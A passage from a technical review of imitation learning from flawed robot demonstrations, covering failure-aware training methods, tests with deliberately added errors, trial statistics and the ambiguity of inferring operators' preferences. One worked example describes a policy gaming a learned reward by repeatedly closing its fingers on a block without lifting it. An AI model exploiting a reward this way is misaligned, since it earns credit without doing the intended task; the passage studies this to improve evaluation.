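Islam proposes narrowing the penalty further with a method called CHALIDE, which first groups stretches of behavior into strategies. It then searches for the point where a failed run departs from the expected strategy and penalizes the policy only around that point, using a time-dependent weight. In the block task, this would ideally penalize the botched grasp but not the approach. CHALIDE also requires the learned reward to rank some strategies above others.

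Islam's dissertation tests a different method, CCHAL, which also uses failures selectively but never directly penalizes the policy for copying them. Most of the data are hospital records, where a failed trajectory is that of a patient who went into septic shock. CCHAL is meant to find the decisions that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. For each moment, it finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who did well and the 15 most similar among patients who did badly, all with the same initial level of risk. It then measures how much the treatments differ between the two groups. If doctors treated 12 of the 15 patients in each group, the score is 0. If they treated 12 in one group and 3 in the other, the score is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, before a final rescaling.

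Matching on initial risk matters because a patient can deteriorate despite the right treatment. Without matching, the method could wrongly identify treatments that doctors reserve for the sickest patients as causes of shock.

In CCHAL, failed cases influence the policy only indirectly. The policy clones only the good cases and gives the most weight to high-scoring decisions. CCHAL uses the failed cases to learn a reward, ranking every good case above every bad one with the same kind of pairwise loss as T-REX. It then uses the reward to divide the records into phases again, and the policy learns from the new division.

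Islam used the Jaccard score, which is 1 for perfect overlap, to measure how well the policies predicted the recorded decisions. Removing the failures from reward learning lowered the score from 0.794 to 0.540 on records from the Mayo Clinic, from 0.605 to 0.468 at a second hospital system, and from 0.890 to 0.776 on a public set of intensive-care records. On data from a tutoring program, the score fell only from 0.633 to 0.623.

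These differences are large, but it is hard to attribute them to the failures. Removing either of CCHAL's two other components lowered its scores by almost the same amount. The three reduced versions scored 0.540, 0.545 and 0.558 on the Mayo data, and 0.467, 0.468 and 0.468 at the second hospital system. All three also did worse than THEMES, an older and simpler method that scored 0.744 on the Mayo data and 0.517 at the second system. Three unrelated changes would not usually have such similar effects, so the components may work only in combination, or the full version may differ from the others in some other way. Agreement with doctors' decisions also doesn't show that patients would have done better.

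### When failures add information

A policy trained only on successes already avoids some errors, because successful runs contain fewer of them. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) study when training on failures as well improves the policy further in *Learning from Failures*. They analyze an idealized learner with unlimited data and no restrictions on its policy, mostly on single-decision tasks.

Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the recordings, $Q(s,a)$ the probability that an action succeeds and $V(s)$ the overall success rate in that state. By Bayes' rule, the shares of an action among the successes and among the failures are

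$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{\pi_0(a|s)\,Q(s,a)}{V(s)}, \qquad \pi^-(a|s) = \frac{\pi_0(a|s)\,(1-Q(s,a))}{1-V(s)}.$$

Cloning only the successes, called *success conditioning*, produces $\pi^+$. Suppose operators grip a block across its middle in 60% of demonstrations, succeeding 90% of the time, and by its edge in the other 40%, succeeding 50% of the time. Their overall success rate is 74%. The middle grip accounts for 73% of the successes, so the clone uses it 73% of the time and succeeds in 79.2% of trials.

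The policy still grips the edge 27% of the time. The edge grip accounts for 77% of the failures, which shows that it is unreliable and not just a grip that operators used less often. The successes alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

The combined objective compares an action $a_+$ from the successes with an action $a_-$ from the failures in the same state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta + \ln\pi(a_-|s) - \ln\pi(a_+|s)\big]_+ \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\ln\pi(a_+|s).$$

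The brackets count only when positive, so the comparison stops mattering once the successful action leads by a margin of $\delta$. The second term is ordinary cloning of the successes, and here a larger $\lambda$ means more weight on them. If the margin is so large that no pair reaches it, collecting the terms gives a simple solution,

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi^+(a|s) + \frac{\pi^+(a|s) - \pi^-(a|s)}{\lambda},$$

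provided that no probability comes out negative. The policy starts from the successes and shifts toward actions that are more common among successes than among failures. In the grasping example with $\lambda = 5$, it uses the middle grip 83% of the time.

If $\lambda$ falls below 1.85 in this example, the formula gives the edge grip a negative probability. Only the margin then stops training from pushing that grip's probability toward zero forever. CARF's limit prevents the same problem.

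A small margin can make the failures harmful. Some edge grips succeed by luck and some middle grips fail. Comparisons that favor the middle grip stop counting once its lead reaches the margin, but the misleading ones keep pulling the other way. Sarangi and Sinha reduce this problem with a second version of the objective, which measures the lead relative to the original policy. With no extra weight on successes ($\lambda = 0$) and a margin of 0.2, the two versions give these results:

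| Training | Uses middle grip | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (original operators) | 60% | 74.0% |
| Successes only | 73% | 79.2% |
| Both, large margin, $\lambda = 5$ | 83% | 83.2% |
| Comparisons only, small margin | 55% | 72.0% |
| Comparisons only, small margin, relative to the operators | 65% | 75.9% |

For one-decision tasks, Sarangi and Sinha prove that both versions do at least as well as success conditioning when $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are large enough. The thresholds depend on success probabilities that a user wouldn't know. Both versions do strictly better only if the actions that sometimes succeed have different success rates, and the guaranteed gain grows with the variance of those rates.

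If every action either always works or never works, failed demonstrations add nothing, because the successful ones contain only actions that always work, and copying them is already perfect. So for a one-step task, failures are most useful against errors that often still end in success, such as a sloppy grip, since errors that always cause failure never appear in the successful demonstrations.

The relative version is at least as good as the plain one when the original policy already favors the better actions, and the plain version is at least as good when the original policy favors the worse ones.

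For tasks with several steps, the only one of these guarantees that still holds is that the relative version never does worse than the original policy. Sarangi and Sinha construct a task where success conditioning beats both versions at every finite setting of $\lambda$ and $\delta$. Both versions evaluate each action as if the original policy would continue from there, but the new policy continues differently. An approach that usually failed for clumsy operators might be the best one for a policy that has learned to grasp properly. Robotics tasks usually have several steps, so the theory offers little assurance for methods such as CARF.

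Their main experiment is a search task that fits the one-decision theory. A language model receives a query and generates text that identifies relevant passages among 8.84 million. A second model scores the passages, and that score serves as the success probability. The researchers started from an early, a middle and a final version of the search model. The table shows the average score of sampled answers for the early and final versions.

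| Training | Early | Final |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 |
| Successes only | 0.647 | 0.695 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 |
| DPO plus successes | 0.527 | 0.657 |
| Both, plain version | 0.683 | 0.720 |
| Both, relative version | 0.684 | 0.723 |

DPO (direct preference optimization), a common way to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered the early model's score below that of the untrained starting point. The two versions with a margin beat training on successes by 0.025 or more throughout. The three training runs varied by only around 0.001, so these gains are not noise. The comparison somewhat favors the new objectives, because the researchers picked the best of 45 settings for each but trained on successes in only one way.

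The experiment also shows that the right training depends on how people will use the model. Search engines return a ranked list, not a random sample. When the researchers scored the model's list of most likely answers, training the early model on successes alone lowered the average score from 0.394 to 0.386, while the relative version raised it to 0.470.

### Failed runs of language-model agents

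The same theory applies to a language model if one treats its whole response as a single action. For an agent that takes many steps, this makes the comparison crude. Suppose an agent fixing a program opens the right file in both a successful and a failed run, but in the failed run it then makes a wrong edit before correctly running the tests. The shared first step cancels because it is equally likely in both runs. Training penalizes every step of the failed run from the wrong edit onward, including running the tests. Sarangi and Sinha cite earlier work in which negative examples for single steps helped assign credit more accurately.

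In coding and mathematics, a program that checks the final answer gives the same verdict every time, so for complete responses, failures should add nothing. Yet gains from training on failures have been reported on such problems, and Sarangi and Sinha acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for them. Limited data is a likely explanation, because a real model has to generalize from a small number of successes, and failures can reveal where it generalizes wrongly.

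Negative-aware training, introduced in 2024, labels each run with a short text that says whether it succeeded, trains the agent on all the runs, and asks for a successful run when the agent is in use. The labels resemble the tables that Miyamoto and colleagues attach to their robot runs. Under the ideal assumptions, this method gains nothing, because a model that has learned each kind of run perfectly will produce $\pi^+$ when asked for success, just as it would if trained only on successes. Any benefit has to come from what the two kinds of run have in common, such as how to call a tool or read its output.

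Success conditioning has no successful examples to learn from on tasks that the demonstrator never completes. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan et al., 2025) addresses this gap by adding useful actions from an expert model's failed runs to the training data. Copying these actions can teach an agent part of a hard task. But with no successful run for comparison, it is harder to tell which of the expert's actions were useful.

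## Testing whether the intended behavior was recovered

A good way to test whether a policy trained on flawed demonstrations does what the operators meant is to use errors that the team added on purpose. Ordinary recordings aren't enough, because nobody knows for certain which actions in them were slips.

### A test with known errors

The test begins with a clean reference set. An operator states the goal before each run and reviews the recording afterward, and the team drops any run with a mistake. The team holds back some clean runs for scoring. It then records more runs with three kinds of error and keeps each kind in its own data set, since a method that handles one may fail on another.

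| Error | How to add it | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Replace the operator's command at random steps | The run may still succeed |
| Crash endings | Drive the arm into the table late in the run | The states after the crash contain no good actions |
| Steady bias | Show the operator the block 1 cm to the left of where it is | The error is the same in every affected run |

The robot should carry out the altered commands while the operator is still in control, so that the operator has to deal with each slip as it happens and supplies a real correction. Liu and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning by changing actions in finished recordings, so the errors had no consequences. If the software logs both the operator's command and the altered one, the team knows what the operator intended at every slip.

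For crash endings and biases, the share of flawed runs should range from zero to more than half. Testing at zero shows how much the method hurts performance when all the runs are clean, and testing above half shows what happens when good behavior is no longer the majority. For slips, a few percent of steps is more realistic. Flawed runs are best added to a fixed number of clean ones. If they replace clean runs instead, the policy may do worse only because it has less good data.

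The team then compares the method with plain training on all the data, on only the successful runs, and on only the clean runs. Suppose these three baselines produce policies that succeed in 50%, 70% and 80% of trials, and the method's policy succeeds in 74%. The method has closed 24 points of the 30-percentage-point gap between training on all the data and training on clean runs, but training on only the successful runs would have closed 20. The team should fix the method's settings, such as a cutoff, before seeing these results. It should also report separately how many of the added errors the method found and how well the policy performs.

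### What each score can hide

As the audits of curation metrics showed, a filter can detect bad runs well without improving the policy. One reason is that detection scores usually count every error equally. Suppose a data set contains 100 slips, 90 during the reach and 10 as the fingers close, and only the slips at the grasp make the policy fail. Removing the 90 reach slips would eliminate 90% of the errors without fixing the policy, whereas removing only the 10 grasp slips would fix it. Reporting detection separately for each stage of the task would reveal the difference.

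A success rate doesn't show how a policy succeeds or fails. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes a policy that turned a cup upside down in 33.5% of simulated trials. In 89 of the 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position, which is a different problem from dropping the cup. Success rates also depend on the time limit. Two tasks had lower success rates in simulation than in the real world. For one of them, turning a mug upright, the real-world rate was similarly low when trials were cut off at the simulator's time limit.

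The team also had evaluators answer yes-or-no questions about each real trial, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it. The share of milestones a policy reaches gives a graded score. Policies with and without broad pretraining differed clearly in success rate on only two of five difficult real tasks, but in graded score on four. The statistical tests also differed, which may explain part of this discrepancy. Because the graded score counts only milestones, an arm that slams the table on its way to the block can still get a perfect score, so unwanted side effects need to be counted separately. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark in which measures of safety, stability and failure by stage distinguish policies with similar success rates.

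These judgments contain errors. A second group of people reviewed about 27% of the TRI team's nearly 2,700 real trials. They disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of cases and about individual questions in 6.3%.

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly and still produce a useless policy. Suppose a robot closes its fingers on a block once and lifts it in 20 successful runs, and misses the block in 20 failed runs. The learned reward gives one point each time the fingers close on the block. Every success scores 1 and every failure scores 0, so the reward correctly ranks all 400 pairs of a success and a failure. A new policy trained on this reward, with 100 steps per run, reaches the block in 20 steps and then opens and closes the fingers on it every 4 steps, earning 20 points without lifting the block.

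The demonstrations couldn't expose this flaw, because nobody had grasped the block repeatedly. CIQL's strong correlation between reward and run length is weak evidence for the same reason. A better test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it and measure whether that policy completes the real task. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated arm needed an exceptionally accurate reward to learn to pick up and place an object. They recommend that a reward model's training data cover the states the new policy will visit, which may lie well outside the demonstrations.

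If the true reward is known, the learned reward can be compared with it directly, but a small numerical difference doesn't guarantee that both favor the same behavior. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for lifting the block differ by only 0.02 but favor opposite behavior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses this problem with a distance that first removes differences that can't affect the order of policies and then puts both rewards on the same scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards order all policies the same way and 1 when they order them in reverse.

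### How many trials it takes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. The 80% is only an estimate of its true success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which covers automated robot training, uses the Wilson interval. With $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the lower and upper limits are

$$\frac{k + \tfrac12 z^2 \pm z\sqrt{\tfrac{k(n-k)}{n} + \tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 16 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. For 8 in 10, it runs from 49% to 94%.

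Papers on robot hands typically report only 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), repeats a warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise."

Comparing two policies takes more trials than most projects run. *Physical AI* estimates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points. Even that seems too few for most such comparisons, because with 100 trials per policy and success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points.

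Rare accidents are even harder to measure. A policy that crashes in 2% of trials has a 67% chance of completing 20 trials without a crash, and a team would need 149 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The team can check whether a policy has copied the crashes in its training data by starting extra trials from the states just before those crashes.

Sequential tests can reduce the number of trials by letting a team stop early. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn against adding trials after a standard fixed-size test shows no clear winner, because this invalidates the test. Their method, STEP, lets the team check the results after every pair of trials. The team chooses the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. The test stops early if the evidence is strong and gives no verdict if the policies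 are too close to tell apart. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

Graded scores can save more. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each trial a progress score $r$ between 0 and 1. Their test keeps a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with the new policy and one with the old, it updates

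$$X \leftarrow X\,\big(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big).$$

The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair counts, and the method chooses it using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the team can declare the new policy better as soon as $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy always scores 0.9, the old one always scores 0.5 and $\xi$ stays at 0.5, each pair multiplies $X$ by 1.2 and the test ends after 17 pairs. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure.

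People who run the trials can also bias them, for example by placing a block more carefully for the policy they hope will win. In the TRI LBM Team's protocol, evaluators don't know which policy is running. They test every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement, and use an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places. Each policy gets 50 real-world trials or 200 simulated ones per task and condition.

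The team also uses stricter statistical tests when it compares more policies. The test with known errors needs a similar correction because it involves 36 comparisons (three baselines, three kinds of error and four error shares). If the method made no difference, about two of them would still look significant at the usual 5% level.

The trials also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that when each job in a factory simulation starts from the state the last one left, counting jobs as separate observations understates the uncertainty. It recommends counting whole runs instead. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, so a hundred trials with two new mugs show little about mugs in general.

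Intervals computed from repeated trials of one trained policy leave out the randomness of training, as the TRI LBM Team acknowledges. That randomness was very large in some of the filtering audits. Suppose a method's success rate averages 70% across training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one training run and 150 trials, the standard error of the method's average is about 11 points. Splitting the 150 trials evenly across five training runs reduces it to about 6.

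### What behavior alone cannot settle

The example of the misleading camera angle showed that a steady aiming error looks the same as a preference. More generally, any recorded behavior fits more than one account of what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, false beliefs and slips. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

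Every possible reward fits some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. If an operator always grips the block 1 cm left of center, at least four explanations fit:

| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses |
|---|---|
| To grip the center | Aims for it but sees the block 1 cm too far left |
| To grip 1 cm left of center | Aims accurately |
| To grip anywhere except 1 cm left of center | Always picks the worst action |
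| Nothing in particular | Always moves the same way |

The argument assumes that the learner already knows the operator's policy perfectly, so more recordings can't help.

The simplest explanation is probably not the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The last three explanations are about as short as any can be, because each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. The second, for example, assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the operator does and 0 to everything else. A realistic account of human biases is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only qualitatively.

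A second problem doesn't depend on that argument. In any reasonable pair of planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The behavior is the same and the program is hardly longer, but the new reward implies that the operator wants the opposite. Simplicity therefore can't show whether the operator wants the block lifted or left on the table.

Occasional slips are ambiguous in the same way. An operator who hits the cups on 2% of passes may be doing so by mistake, or may want to hit them now and then. Adding a lapse rate to the Boltzmann model resolves this only by assuming the hits are mistakes.

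Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring what people want from their behavior. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share "normative assumptions", the paper's term for assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. A learner also needs some of these assumptions and can get them in several ways.

One approach is to assume a form for the errors. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each executed command as the intended one plus Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. They admit that this is a compromise on realism. Noise that averages zero can't explain a steady bias that pushes every run to the left, so the model has to treat that offset as intended.

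Outcome labels help if the bias affects the outcome. If gripping left of center usually drops the block, a failure label is evidence that the operator didn't want that result. But when the gripper is wide enough to lift the block anyway, every run succeeds and the labels can't be used to detect the offset. Corrections give more specific evidence than outcome labels, because an operator who closes the fingers on the left, then opens them and moves to the center has shown which grip they intended, provided the second action is the better one.

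A team can also ask the operator directly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) covers targeted questions for cases where the reward remains underspecified. The answers still need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

A team can also watch the operator perform tasks whose goals are known. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network on pairs of behavior and known rewards, so it learns to predict one from the other without a model of the planner. For the block, a team could ask the operator to grip a series of marked spots. If every grip lands 1 cm to the left of its mark, the network can learn to correct for the offset. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this approach is as accurate as the behavior allows. But the operator has to behave the same way on new tasks as on the training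 tasks.

A learner can also infer the correct values from a person who makes a mistake, if it knows what that person believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives an example in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code, and the learner knows what the evaluator believed about the code.

The steady-bias test should therefore include a second data set in which the operator grips 1 cm left of center on purpose. The recorded actions are the same as in the first set, where the offset is accidental. A method that moves both grips to the center has a built-in preference for the center, and one that leaves both unchanged assumes the operator aimed accurately. A method should correct only the accidental offset, which requires information beyond the recorded behavior.

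### When the assumed demonstrator is slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error in the reward, but it doesn't cover lapses. Their measure of model error also makes rare slips easy to overlook, because it weights each action by how often the person takes it. In the lapse calculation, the divergence between the operator and the Boltzmann model was only 0.10 with ten cups, but it rises to 1.9 with a hundred because the model then gives a collision almost no probability.

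Their experiment with human players used a policy cloned from ten people playing a lunar-landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers gradually moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play toward this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. But the only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, so the experiment couldn't show whether a method would infer the wrong penalty for crashing, or settle how it handles rare, serious errors in general.

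*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) has the most relevant result for rare, large errors. Even if a Boltzmann model describes the demonstrator inaccurately, the reward inferred from unlimited data has the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any worse one in every state. Otherwise, the method has no such guarantee. Lapses that are equally likely to produce any action meet this condition, so a robot that uses the inferred reward in the same environment will still steer around the cups if it can.

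The inferred reward ranks the other policies less reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that it preserves the whole order only if the model's sole error is its precision $\beta$. With a 4% lapse rate, a true gap of 10 appears as 3.89 and a gap of 1 appears as 0.95. Suppose a robot must hit either a stack of ten cups or five single cups. The true penalty is 10 for the stack and 1 for each single cup, or 5 in total. The inferred penalties are 3.89 for the stack and 4.75 for the five single cups, so the robot hits the stack.

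Even the guarantee about optimal policies has limits. It assumes that we know how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. With camera images, a state may occur only once, so a slip can be the only action recorded there. A steady bias can also violate the condition. *Human irrationality* describes a person in a grid world who looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. A Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics change.

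Models that assume a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerate no misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends earlier work with conditions that describe every error each standard model tolerates.

The discount factor is another part of the model that is easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate prove in their 2024 paper that a nearly correct value may not give a nearly correct reward, as they had presumed in 2022 that it would. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the order of policies unchanged if $\gamma$ is the true discount factor. If the learner uses 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$ remains in the reward. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this extra term can outweigh the real reward. The problem can arise even with a perfect demonstrator. Restricting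 the possible rewards may prevent it, as long as the true reward remains among them.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the demonstrator's policy can reverse the inferred order of policies. For example, under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, an operator whose two grips differ in value by 0.01 uses the better one 50.25% of the time. If slips reduce that to 49.75%, the inferred preference reverses. Their measure counts this as a total error because it ignores the size of the reward, but the two grips are almost equally good to the operator. Rare slips with high stakes do more to distort the inferred size of a penalty, as in the example of the cups.

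A team can check how much this matters for its own task by fitting the reward under several assumptions and training a policy on each fitted reward. In the cup example, it could assume lapse rates of 0%, 2% and 4%. If all the policies steer around the stack, the uncertainty doesn't affect the robot's behavior. If some take a risky shortcut, the team has to find out how much the operator minds breaking cups.
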